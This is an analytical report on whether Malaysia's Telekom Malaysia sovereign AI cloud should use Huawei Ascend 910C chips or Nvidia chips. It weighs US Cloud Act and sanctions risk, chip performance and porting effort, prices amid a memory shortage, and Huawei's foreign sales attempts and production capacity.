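### Telekom Malaysia operates it on Huawei chips

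Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would barely change the Cloud Act risk, because the operator, the location and the encryption keys would be the same. Malaysia would no longer depend on American licences for accelerators, but would depend on Huawei and indirectly on Beijing. It would also take on a legal risk under General Prohibition 10 that it would avoid by buying Nvidia chips under a valid licence.

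China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work and offers foreign customers no clear way to contest a request in court. Huawei has repeatedly denied that it would hand over customers' data. As with Nvidia, the risk depends heavily on what access the company has after the sale. If Huawei delivered the chips and Telekom Malaysia's staff ran them on an isolated network, data would have few ways to leave. If Huawei also supplied the management software and its engineers did the maintenance, its access would be much closer to an operator's. Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei software, which makes the second arrangement quite likely.

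| Risk | American operator, Nvidia chips | Telekom Malaysia, Nvidia chips | Telekom Malaysia, Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US court obtains the data from the operator | Real | Small | Small |
| Washington orders the operator to stop the service | Real | Small | Small |
| A government restricts new chips or updates | United States | United States | China |
| The chip maker's hardware or software has a hidden weakness | American maker | American maker | Chinese maker |
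| The US punishes the use of the chips | Small | Small | Real |

The first two risks come from the operator and the other three from the chip maker. The two Telekom Malaysia options offer about the same protection from American courts, which is what Anwar usually means by data sovereignty.

The risks tied to the choice of chip maker do not clearly favour Huawei either. A Malaysian official might worry as much about American access to intelligence material as US officials do about Chinese access. But if Malaysia's partners distrusted Huawei hardware, they might share less intelligence, even if it had never leaked anything. The best argument for Huawei is still supply, because Washington has shown that it will restrict AI technology at short notice.

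The Cloud Act could still favour Huawei if Malaysia could get Nvidia chips only by also accepting an American cloud operator. Buying Ascend chips for Telekom Malaysia to run would then keep the data further from American courts. A package sold through the American AI Exports Program could include both chips and an operator, but there is no public sign that Washington has required Malaysia to take them together.

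But the US government objects to the principle behind the project. Geist argued in *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026) that Washington combines the Cloud Act with trade pressure on countries that try to move data beyond its reach. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 Rubio gave diplomats until 19 December to challenge foreign policies that could exclude American companies from government contracts over concerns about US access to data. Malaysia could therefore face American complaints for reserving the operator's role for a local company, even if it filled the data centre with Nvidia chips.

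## What the Ascend 910C can do and what it costs

Telekom Malaysia could run the sovereign AI cloud on Huawei or Nvidia chips, so the choice also depends on their performance and price. The Ascend 910C is slower than current Nvidia chips, needs more electricity for the same work and has less mature software, but it can run large language models well enough for government offices. It is harder to establish whether the 910C is cheap.

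### The chip

Huawei builds the 910C from two identical dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and packages them with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying large grids of numbers and 48 for simpler operations, according to Zuo, Lin and colleagues in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The market research firm TrendForce describes the chip as essentially two older 910Bs joined together, with simpler packaging than Nvidia's.

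The 910C performs up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 3.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. It also supports 8-bit whole numbers, but not the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that newer chips use to run models faster.

Sources disagree about who makes the dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) that every 910B and 910C examined by the US government and outside laboratories contained TSMC dies, which Huawei had obtained through another company despite the sanctions. The Chinese news site iFeng reported in August 2026 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the 910C on its second-generation 7-nanometre process, and that only 40% of the output was usable in early 2025. Both accounts may be right, because Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was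 limited. Malaysia could receive either kind, and would face the legal risk with both.

Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 are the obvious alternatives, although many Malaysian buyers have needed a US licence for them since 19 November 2026. *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), from the bank MUFG, lists the H200 and B300. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 B200 chips. *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, from heise online, gives the rack's speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 180 petaflops (180,000 trillion operations a second), or 2,500 trillion per chip. The B200's memory size comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and its memory speed is derived from Patel and colleagues' comparison of whole systems. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, announced the Ascend 950DT's specifications in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD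 Interconnect* (2025).

| Chip | Rated speed (trillions of operations a second) | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Xu |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | MUFG |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s | heise online (speed), Tom's Hardware (memory), Patel and colleagues (memory speed) |
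| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | MUFG |

The TPP figures for the 910C, the 950DT and the B200 are calculated from their rated speeds, while the speeds of the H200 and the B300 are calculated from their TPP.

On paper, the 910C has about 80% of the H200's processing speed and a third of the B200's. Its memory speed is only two-thirds of the H200's, and memory speed often matters more when a chip is running a trained model.

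Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of 8,000, which is lower than the 910C's but still well above the US threshold of 4,800. It improves on the 910C with faster memory, faster links to other chips and support for shorter number formats. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

Huawei's claims suggest that the gain per chip is small. Xu said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as a system of 384 910Cs. The larger system has about 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 80% as much training work as a 910C. The claimed gain for inference is 26.5-fold, so each 950DT would do about 24% more inference work. Large systems lose some speed to communication between chips, so these averages may understate the new chip's performance.

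Malaysia's interest in the older 910C is understandable, because Huawei's customers had been using it in large systems since 2025, while the 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026. But a buyer who can wait may do better. Huawei has brought forward one version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Glenn Lockwood's *Ascend 910*.

### Linking 384 chips

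Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In an ordinary cluster, the eight or so chips inside one server exchange data quickly, but traffic between servers is much slower. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs across 48 servers so that any chip can reach any other directly. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the added delay is less than a microsecond.

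Fast links between chips are especially useful for "mixture-of-experts" models, which are divided into specialised parts called experts and use only some of them for each token, or fragment of a word. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The system has to send each token to eight of 256 experts, which are usually on different chips, and then collect the results.

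The whole system delivers 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.7 times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Patel and colleagues calculate that it also has 3.6 times the memory. The comparison overstates Huawei's advantage, because a customer can buy more than one Nvidia rack, and Nvidia's chips gain far more from shorter number formats.

Electricity is the main drawback. Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145 kilowatts. Per unit of rated speed, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power. It would use 4.9 million kilowatt-hours running all year. At an assumed 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 2.4 million ringgit, compared with 1.1 million for the same speed from Nvidia, excluding cooling. The yearly difference is only about 5% of what the 384 chips would cost at September 2026 prices, but Malaysia would also have to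 build a larger power supply and cooling system.

The network is expensive too. CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, four of which contain only switches. It uses 18 optical transceivers per chip, 6,912 in all, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia links the chips inside its rack with copper cables, which are cheaper and use less power. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar optical network in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei says it has since made optical links far more reliable, but a Malaysian operator would still have thousands more parts to monitor and replace.

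### Measured speed in running models

The most detailed published test of the 910C is by Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei or for SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company that helped write the software. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384. Ninety-six chips processed prompts and the other 160 generated answers, because processing a prompt mostly needs arithmetic, while generating an answer mostly needs fast memory.

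Huawei compared its results with published figures for Nvidia chips and did not run those chips in the same test. The figures for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, came from DeepSeek. Those for the H100 came from developers of SGLang, a free program for running models.

| System | Prompt tokens read per second, per chip | Answer tokens written per second, per chip |
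|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (Huawei) | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100 (SGLang) | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, daily service (DeepSeek) | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, performance test (DeepSeek) | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C therefore reached about 90% of the H100's speed at both jobs. The abstract's higher figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even division of work among the model's experts. Huawei's claim to be more efficient than Nvidia means that the 910C produced more tokens relative to its rated speed, not more tokens per chip or per unit of electricity.

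The conditions differed. The H100 processed 128 requests at once and the 910C processed 96, and the 910C took slightly less time to produce each token. Both results also depend on an assumed 70% success rate for a technique that guesses the next token in advance.

DeepSeek's researchers rated the 910C lower, at 60% of an H100's performance, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Software probably explains much of the gap between 60% and 90%. Xu said that Huawei's engineers worked closely on the 910B and 910C between January and April 2025 so that the chips could keep up with demand for DeepSeek. A Malaysian customer running DeepSeek with Huawei's help might get close to 90%, but one running a less common model would be wise to plan for 60%.

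Either would be fast enough for office work. In Huawei's test, the 160 chips generated 15,360 answers simultaneously, each at about 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. That would serve about 1% of Malaysia's roughly 1.6 million civil servants at once. When Huawei required a token every 15 milliseconds for each answer instead of every 50, each chip's total output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second.

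To run DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C, the engineers had to convert it to 8-bit whole numbers, which can make a model less accurate. They compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests of English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. The converted model never scored more than 0.8 percentage points lower, and on a few tests it scored higher. This is good evidence that the conversion did little harm, although none of the tests was in Malay.

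### Training is less proven

Public evidence on training is thinner and mostly comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a Huawei paper, reports training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The chips did useful work at 30% of their rated speed, a respectable result for a model of this type. This shows that Huawei's own engineers can train a large model on the hardware.

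The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but kept running into technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Its engineers are among the best in the field, so a Malaysian team should expect at least as much difficulty.

Xu's speech also implies that a 384-chip system can train on about 290,000 tokens a second. But Xu did not name the model being trained, so the number cannot be compared with anything from Nvidia.

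### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Like CUDA, it includes a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that schedules work, and libraries of ready-made operations. PyTorch, the framework in which most developers write AI models, can use CANN through an adapter from Huawei.

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, and those numbers are the same on any chip. What has to change is the code that processes them. Moving a model that already runs on Nvidia chips typically involves these steps:

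1. Install Huawei's driver, CANN and the PyTorch adapter, and change the code to call the Ascend chip instead of an Nvidia one.
2. Find any operations that CANN lacks. Developers often write the most demanding parts of a model directly for CUDA, and somebody has to replace these or rewrite them in Huawei's own programming language, Ascend C.
3. Convert the number format if necessary. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, for example, which the 910C does not support.
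4. Check that the model gives the same answers as before.
5. Tune the code until it runs at an acceptable speed.

To get near the H100's speed, Zuo and colleagues wrote new operations for sending data between chips, redesigned the way the model handles attention (the step that relates each word to the others) and developed a new method of number conversion. They call the process "almost friction-free" for existing work, but their test suggests that getting good performance takes more effort than that. A basic version of the model might well have worked with few changes, but much more slowly.

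Huawei knows that software is a weakness. Xu said customers had raised "many issues" with Ascend, and promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025 so that outsiders could fix and extend it. Huawei also redesigned the Ascend 950 partly to make it easier to program. iFeng reports that the 950PR, a cheaper version for processing prompts and making recommendations, is compatible with more than 90% of CUDA's core interfaces, a benefit Malaysia would not get with the 910C.

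Running models for government offices avoids most of these problems. A ministry can use a few popular models that Huawei has already adapted. If a server fails, staff can restart it and users lose a few seconds. Staff can also find mistakes fairly easily by comparing answers with those from an Nvidia system.

In training, the software also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, so every operation needs a reliable backward version too. Thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a failure in one can stop them all. Small numerical errors can build up and ruin the model without causing an obvious fault. Researchers also keep inventing new designs, which usually appear on CUDA first.

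Telekom Malaysia would have the advantage of some staff who know the tools, because its cloud already offers ModelArts, which is also Huawei's software for managing CloudMatrix systems.

### Prices and the memory shortage

A 910C board sold in China for more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) in September 2026, up from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The 950PR had risen from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with private negotiations, and Huawei did not comment.

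Three days before that story, Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) said that Huawei's "steep discounts" offered cheaper computing during a global memory shortage. It did not say how large the discounts were or whether Huawei had offered Malaysia one. TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* said Malaysia was considering the chips because of data, not price. But a Malaysian operator would protect the data about equally well with either make of chip, so price may matter more than TNW suggests.

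Huawei has little ordinary commercial reason to cut its prices. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, as Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026), and iFeng described resellers charging over 30% extra. If Huawei did offer Malaysia a large discount, it probably did so to win a prestigious foreign customer. Malaysia would then have to ask whether the discount would also apply to later orders and spare parts.

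"Discount" could also just mean that the 910C costs less than an Nvidia chip, which is true, but price alone is a poor measure of value. At $16,400, the 910C costs about $20 for each trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H200 would have to cost about $20,000 to match that, well below what Nvidia's customers usually pay. A B200 would match it at about $51,000, and many buyers have probably paid less. The 910C therefore looks like good value compared with the H200 but not the B200.

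Huawei has also claimed that the 950PR runs models 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at a quarter of the cost, according to Uko in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (2026). This comparison is of almost no use to Malaysia because Nvidia weakened the H20 to meet US limits on sales to China.

The memory shortage affects both suppliers, but Huawei more. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply of advanced high-bandwidth memory. The United States tightened controls on sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Reuters' sources said Chinese chip makers were relying increasingly on the grey market, where they typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the Ascend 950 series but has not explained where or how it is made.

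Waiting for prices to fall may not help. SK Hynix has sold out of high-bandwidth memory through 2029, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026), and Semafor reported that the wider shortage could last through 2030.

### What 2 billion ringgit could buy

Bloomberg's sources said the number of chips was unclear, but a rough calculation can still show the scale. The following split is an assumption, as is the idea that the money has to cover five years of operation:

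| Item | Assumed cost (million ringgit) |
|---|---|
| Buildings, power supply and cooling | 600 |
| Networking, storage and ordinary servers | 500 |
| Electricity, staff and software for five years | 400 |
| AI chips | 500 |

That leaves about $123.5 million for chips. The Huawei prices below are the prices in China that Reuters reported, with no discount or export mark-up. The Nvidia prices, $35,000 for an H200 and $45,000 for a B200, are assumptions because Nvidia does not publish a price list. The 950DT's 16-bit speed is assumed to be half its 8-bit speed.

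| Chip | Price | Number of chips | Total 16-bit speed (exaflops) | Total memory speed (petabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 7,530 | 6.0 | 24 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,255 | 3,310 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Nvidia H200 | $35,000 | 3,530 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Nvidia B200 | $45,000 | 2,740 | 6.9 | 22 |

An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. On these assumptions, the 910C easily beats the H200 and roughly matches the B200. If it performs as DeepSeek's researchers found, its useful speed would be about a quarter lower than the table shows, equivalent to 4.5 exaflops on the Nvidia chips.

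Using the same building budget for every chip also favours Huawei. In CloudMatrix systems, 7,530 Ascend 910Cs would need about 11 megawatts, compared with 5.5 megawatts for the B200s. If each megawatt of data centre costs 40 million ringgit to build, the B200s would save about 220 million ringgit on construction, plus more than 100 million on electricity over five years. Malaysia could spend some of the savings on extra chips. The 910Cs would also need about 135,000 optical transceivers.

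The number of chips depends heavily on how much of the budget goes to them. If Telekom Malaysia used its existing data centres and the budget covered only the initial purchase, 1.2 billion ringgit might be available for chips, enough for about 18,000 910Cs. A 30% discount would raise any of the 910C totals by about 43%.

Even the smaller system would be very large for office use. At the rate in Huawei's test, 7,530 910Cs could write about 450,000 answers at once, enough to serve more than a quarter of the civil service simultaneously. They could also train, in about 64 days, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations, if they matched the 30% of rated speed that Huawei achieved with Pangu. If MCMC only wants to run finished models, it could buy far fewer chips of either make, and the difference in chip prices would affect the total cost much less. If it wants to train large models, it would need most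 of this capacity and would be relying on Ascend chips for the job at which they have the weakest record outside Huawei.

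## Huawei's attempts to sell AI chips abroad, 2025 to 2026

Malaysia would be buying from a company with almost no record of exporting AI chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 Huawei had been offering Ascend chips to foreign customers for more than a year without completing a deal. No sale appears to have come to light since.

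Huawei or a partner can bring chips into a foreign country without a sale by installing its own machines there. The best-known example is Skyvast's eight-chip server in Malaysia, which nobody has independently inspected. Huawei also offers foreign customers remote access to chips that stay in China, but no customer appears to have announced that it accepted the offer.

### The offers of 2025

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, in a story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering its older 910B chips in the low thousands. It was not ready to export the 910C, because it had too few and wanted to sell them to Chinese companies that could not get the best American chips. Foreign customers could instead rent time on a CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs, in a Chinese data centre.

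Renting lets developers try Huawei's software while the chips stay in China. It would not work for Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud, because the data would have to leave the country.

| Country | Huawei's offer | Last reported response |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 910Bs in the low thousands | No interest (July 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | 910Bs in the low thousands | Open to buying, no final deal (July 2025) |
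| Thailand | 910Bs in the low thousands | Unclear (July 2025) |
| Malaysia | About 3,000 Ascend chips through Skyvast | Government disowned the project (May 2025) |
| Egypt | 2,008 chips, mostly Ascend 950s | Signed a separate Nvidia-based project (September 2026) |

Recent chip deals explain the Emirates' lack of interest more simply than the US warning of May 2025 does. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had just struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, to arrive over several years, and a few thousand of Huawei's second-best chips would have added little. Saudi Arabia was more receptive, and one person described talks with its data and AI authority as advanced. But a state-backed Saudi AI fund had said it would divest from China if the US asked.

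The offers divided the Trump administration. Some officials wanted to approve American chip sales to the Gulf quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and ship them more chips later. Others thought Huawei's offers were small enough that the United States could take its time and demand strict security conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told lawmakers that Washington "shouldn't take too much comfort" in Huawei's low production.

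In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised sales of American chips to two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, according to Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026). In July 2026, the department moved the Emirates into the same export group as close US allies, according to Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026).

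### The Egyptian bid of August 2026

Unlike its 2025 offers, Huawei's offer to Egypt included the company's best chip. In response to a government tender, Huawei proposed to export 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training AI models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would run trained models in two smaller clusters. Huawei promised to build everything in 12 months.

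According to Adeli, the system would have served the Egyptian military, surveillance agencies and other public bodies, and supported a national population database. That makes it the closest parallel to Malaysia's plan to hold military and intelligence data on Huawei chips.

The order was small. If all 2,008 chips were Ascend 950DTs, their combined TPP would be about 16 million, equal to that of roughly 270 Nvidia B300s. The Ascends would cost about $75 million at the September 2026 price in China.

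Stan reported on 26 August that the State Department was trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo. Xi came on 1 September and agreed with Egypt's president to "expand cooperation" on AI. After he left, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data centre developers.

On 8 September three companies signed agreements for what they called Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, using Nvidia technology. Vodafone Business would provide cloud services and bring in corporate customers, Cassava Technologies would operate the data centres, and Elsewedy Electric would handle power and construction (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). By 24 September Egypt's communications ministry was also preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing and skills (Whitehead,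 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

Lee's title is only partly right that the deal "went to Washington". Nvidia is American, but Vodafone is British, Elsewedy is Egyptian and Cassava is pan-African. It is unclear whether their project was connected to the State Department's bid. The reports also do not name a winner of the tender Huawei entered, so Egypt could in principle still buy Ascend chips for its government systems.

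The size of the Nvidia project is uncertain too. Lee puts it at 200 megawatts for $1 billion, while Williams puts its initial capacity at 20 megawatts. A modern AI data centre usually costs tens of millions of dollars per megawatt, including chips, so $1 billion fits the smaller figure much better. Twenty megawatts could power nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, before allowing for cooling.

The signing came 13 days after the news of Huawei's bid. Companies rarely negotiate a $1 billion project that fast, so the companies involved had probably been negotiating for some time, and Huawei's bid may at most have sped up the talks. Other governments may still conclude that a Huawei bid is a good way to get Washington's attention. If so, a government could invite one without intending to accept it.

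### What the United States offers instead

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Under the order, a group of companies proposes a package and names the countries it wants to sell to. The package has to cover everything a buyer needs:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security measures
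- applications for particular uses, such as health care or education

The order also lists the federal support that a chosen group can seek, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and funding for feasibility studies. This could make a big difference to a government that cannot pay for a data centre up front, but would matter less to Malaysia, which has already announced a budget.

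By late 2026 the United States had publicly offered more permission and diplomatic help than money. It had approved chip sales to the Gulf, eased the rules for the Emirates and tried to organise the Egyptian bid. In November it agreed to cooperate with Malaysia on the sovereign AI cloud. It is unclear how much federal financing the programme had provided.

Huawei has an advantage in speed because it makes its own chips, servers, networking equipment and cloud software. It had promised Egypt a finished system in 12 months while American diplomats were still looking for companies to join a group. Nvidia and AMD are competitors, which may make such a group harder to form.

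A complete American package could also suit Malaysia poorly, because an American cloud operator would bring back the Cloud Act problem. The Egyptian project mostly avoids this problem by combining Nvidia chips with a non-American operator.

### How many chips Huawei can make

In September 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. According to the story, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei was also aiming for 100,000 units of a newer four-die chip, and up to 1.6 million dies in total. That total matches what 600,000 two-die 910Cs and 100,000 four-die chips would need. The plan counted dies Huawei already had in stock as well as new production.

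Huawei usually keeps its production figures secret, and estimates of its output count different things:

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US official, cited by Advisor Perspectives | AI chips Huawei could make, excluding its stockpile of TSMC dies | 200,000 | No figure |
| Gulf News | 910Cs | About 300,000 | About 600,000 planned |
| Epoch AI | 910Cs | No figure | 430,000 |
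| Epoch AI | All Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 28% fewer 910Cs than reportedly planned but far more Ascend chips overall, at 1.5 million. Half of these would be 950PRs, which do not need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI based its estimates on component supplies rather than a count of finished chips, but a Wall Street Journal report also put Huawei's expected shipments at 1.5 million.

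Manufacturing is one constraint. Bloomberg's sources said too many chips came off the production line faulty and that joining two dies in one package was difficult. For the 910C, though, Huawei had already obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million chips if every die worked.

Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US controls of December 2024. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 10 million would be enough for 1.25 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough memory for only about 240,000 Huawei chips that year, all 950DTs.

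### Demand in China

Huawei can already sell more chips in China than it can make. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Smaller Chinese chip makers, including Cambricon and MetaX, were also raising their prices sharply, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). This made it hard for customers to avoid the shortage by changing supplier.

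Demand for Chinese chips may rise further. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing four unnamed people, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese alternatives (also published by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The companies were reacting to new US limits on renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in South-east Asia.

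Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget away from Nvidia. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, four and a half times the budget of Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. That would buy about 136,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at the September 2026 price, though Tencent would spend some of the money on other hardware and on chips from Enflame, a company it backs. One of the sources still expected Huawei to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier.

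The companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the limits, and Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba and ByteDance also planned to spend more on their own chips. Even so, the sources said Chinese factories could not meet demand.

The new US rule could make Ascend chips harder to get in Malaysia. It is pushing Chinese companies out of rented data centres with Nvidia chips, which gives them a reason to buy the Ascend chips that Malaysia was considering.

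### What a Malaysian order would add

Malaysia has not published an order size, so the estimate below covers a wide range. A pilot system might have 1,000 chips, and the Skyvast plan had 3,000. At Chinese prices, 500 million ringgit would buy about 7,500 chips, and 1.2 billion ringgit would buy about 18,000. The table compares these orders with Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 and with the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expected from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*).

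| Number of 910Cs | Share of 910C output (430,000) | Share of all Ascend output (1.5 million) | Value at $16,400 each | Share of AI chip revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% | $16 million | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% | $49 million | 0.4% |
| 7,500 | 1.7% | 0.5% | $123 million | 1.0% |
| 18,000 | 4.2% | 1.2% | $295 million | 2.5% |

If Huawei met its original target of 600,000 910Cs, the largest order would be 3% of the total. Deliveries might also run into 2027, when Huawei's output will be different. Malaysia would be a minor customer on any of these assumptions. Huawei could fill an order for 7,500 chips with about six days of its estimated 910C production.

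Scarcity is therefore a weak reason to think Huawei would refuse Malaysia. The company could spare a few thousand chips for a customer it badly wanted, and even sell them at a loss. Repeating the deal elsewhere would be harder. Ten countries ordering 7,500 chips each would take 17% of the year's 910Cs and delay deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance.

### The value of an example

The main argument for taking the deal seriously is that other governments would copy it. David Sacks made a version of this argument about the Skyvast plan in May 2025, when he conceded that 3,000 was "not a lot of chips" but called the plan "a harbinger of things to come" (post reproduced in Law (2025), *Huawei Wants More AI Chip Customers In The Middle East, Southeast Asia*). Stan similarly argues that a completed foreign sale would show that demand exists outside China and that Huawei can now supply it.

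A government that trusted Huawei with military data would be an especially good reference customer. Officials elsewhere could ask Malaysian officials whether the chips arrived on time, how often they failed and how much Huawei helped. But a classified system is hard to show to visitors, and Malaysia might prefer not to advertise it. Poor performance could also hurt Huawei. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips is still one of the best-known facts about them.

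Huawei would also gain engineers who know its software. Adeli points out that the company that supplies the chips may later supply the software, maintenance, security systems and next generation of hardware. By then the customer's staff know one set of tools and its programs run on one kind of chip, so changing supplier becomes expensive. This is probably the most durable benefit for Huawei, and Huawei would not need to sell many chips to get it. Telekom Malaysia's existing use of Huawei software would strengthen the effect.

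Malaysia would do less than Chinese AI companies to improve Huawei's chip software for other customers. Epoch AI describes how demanding customers find faults in a chip maker's software, which the maker then fixes for everyone. Chinese AI companies training large models will find many more faults than ministries running a few finished models.

The need for spare parts is a serious objection to buying the chips. If 5% of 7,500 chips failed each year, Telekom Malaysia would need about 1,900 replacements over five years. The 910C depends on older foreign memory that Huawei is running out of, and the newer Ascend 950 probably cannot directly replace a failed 910C in the same system. Malaysia could buy the spares at the start, but that would raise the price by about a quarter. It would also need Huawei engineers or well-trained local staff, since few companies outside China have experience repairing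 these systems.

Fear of US penalties may limit Huawei's sales more than any of this, but better American chips were also available to the buyers that turned Huawei down in 2025.

A Malaysian purchase would be the first real test of the United States' May 2025 warning. If the United States did nothing, the next buyer would have much less to fear. If it put Telekom Malaysia on the Entity List, other state-linked companies would probably avoid Ascend chips for years. Telekom Malaysia would be risking its access to American technology over a deal worth perhaps 1% of Huawei's AI chip revenue, so Malaysia has good reason to wait for another country to buy first.

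If Washington retaliated through Nvidia licences or tariffs without mentioning Huawei, other governments would have to guess whether Huawei's chips were the reason.

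## The September 2026 report that Malaysia is leaning toward Huawei

On 7 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning toward Huawei's chips for its sovereign AI cloud. Malaysia had good reason, though, to let another country test the US warning first. Bloomberg's story, which TNW credits to Faris Mokhtar, Mackenzie Hawkins and Niki Koswanage, relied mostly on people who were not authorized to speak publicly. No official in either country discussed the evaluation on the record.

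### Where each claim comes from

Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's text, and the table below traces its main claims.

| Claim | Bloomberg's source | Other public evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia is seriously evaluating Huawei hardware | Unnamed people | None |
| The chip is the Ascend 910C, and the number is unclear | Unnamed people | None |
| Telekom Malaysia won the operator's role in a public tender | Unnamed people | No tender notice or award |
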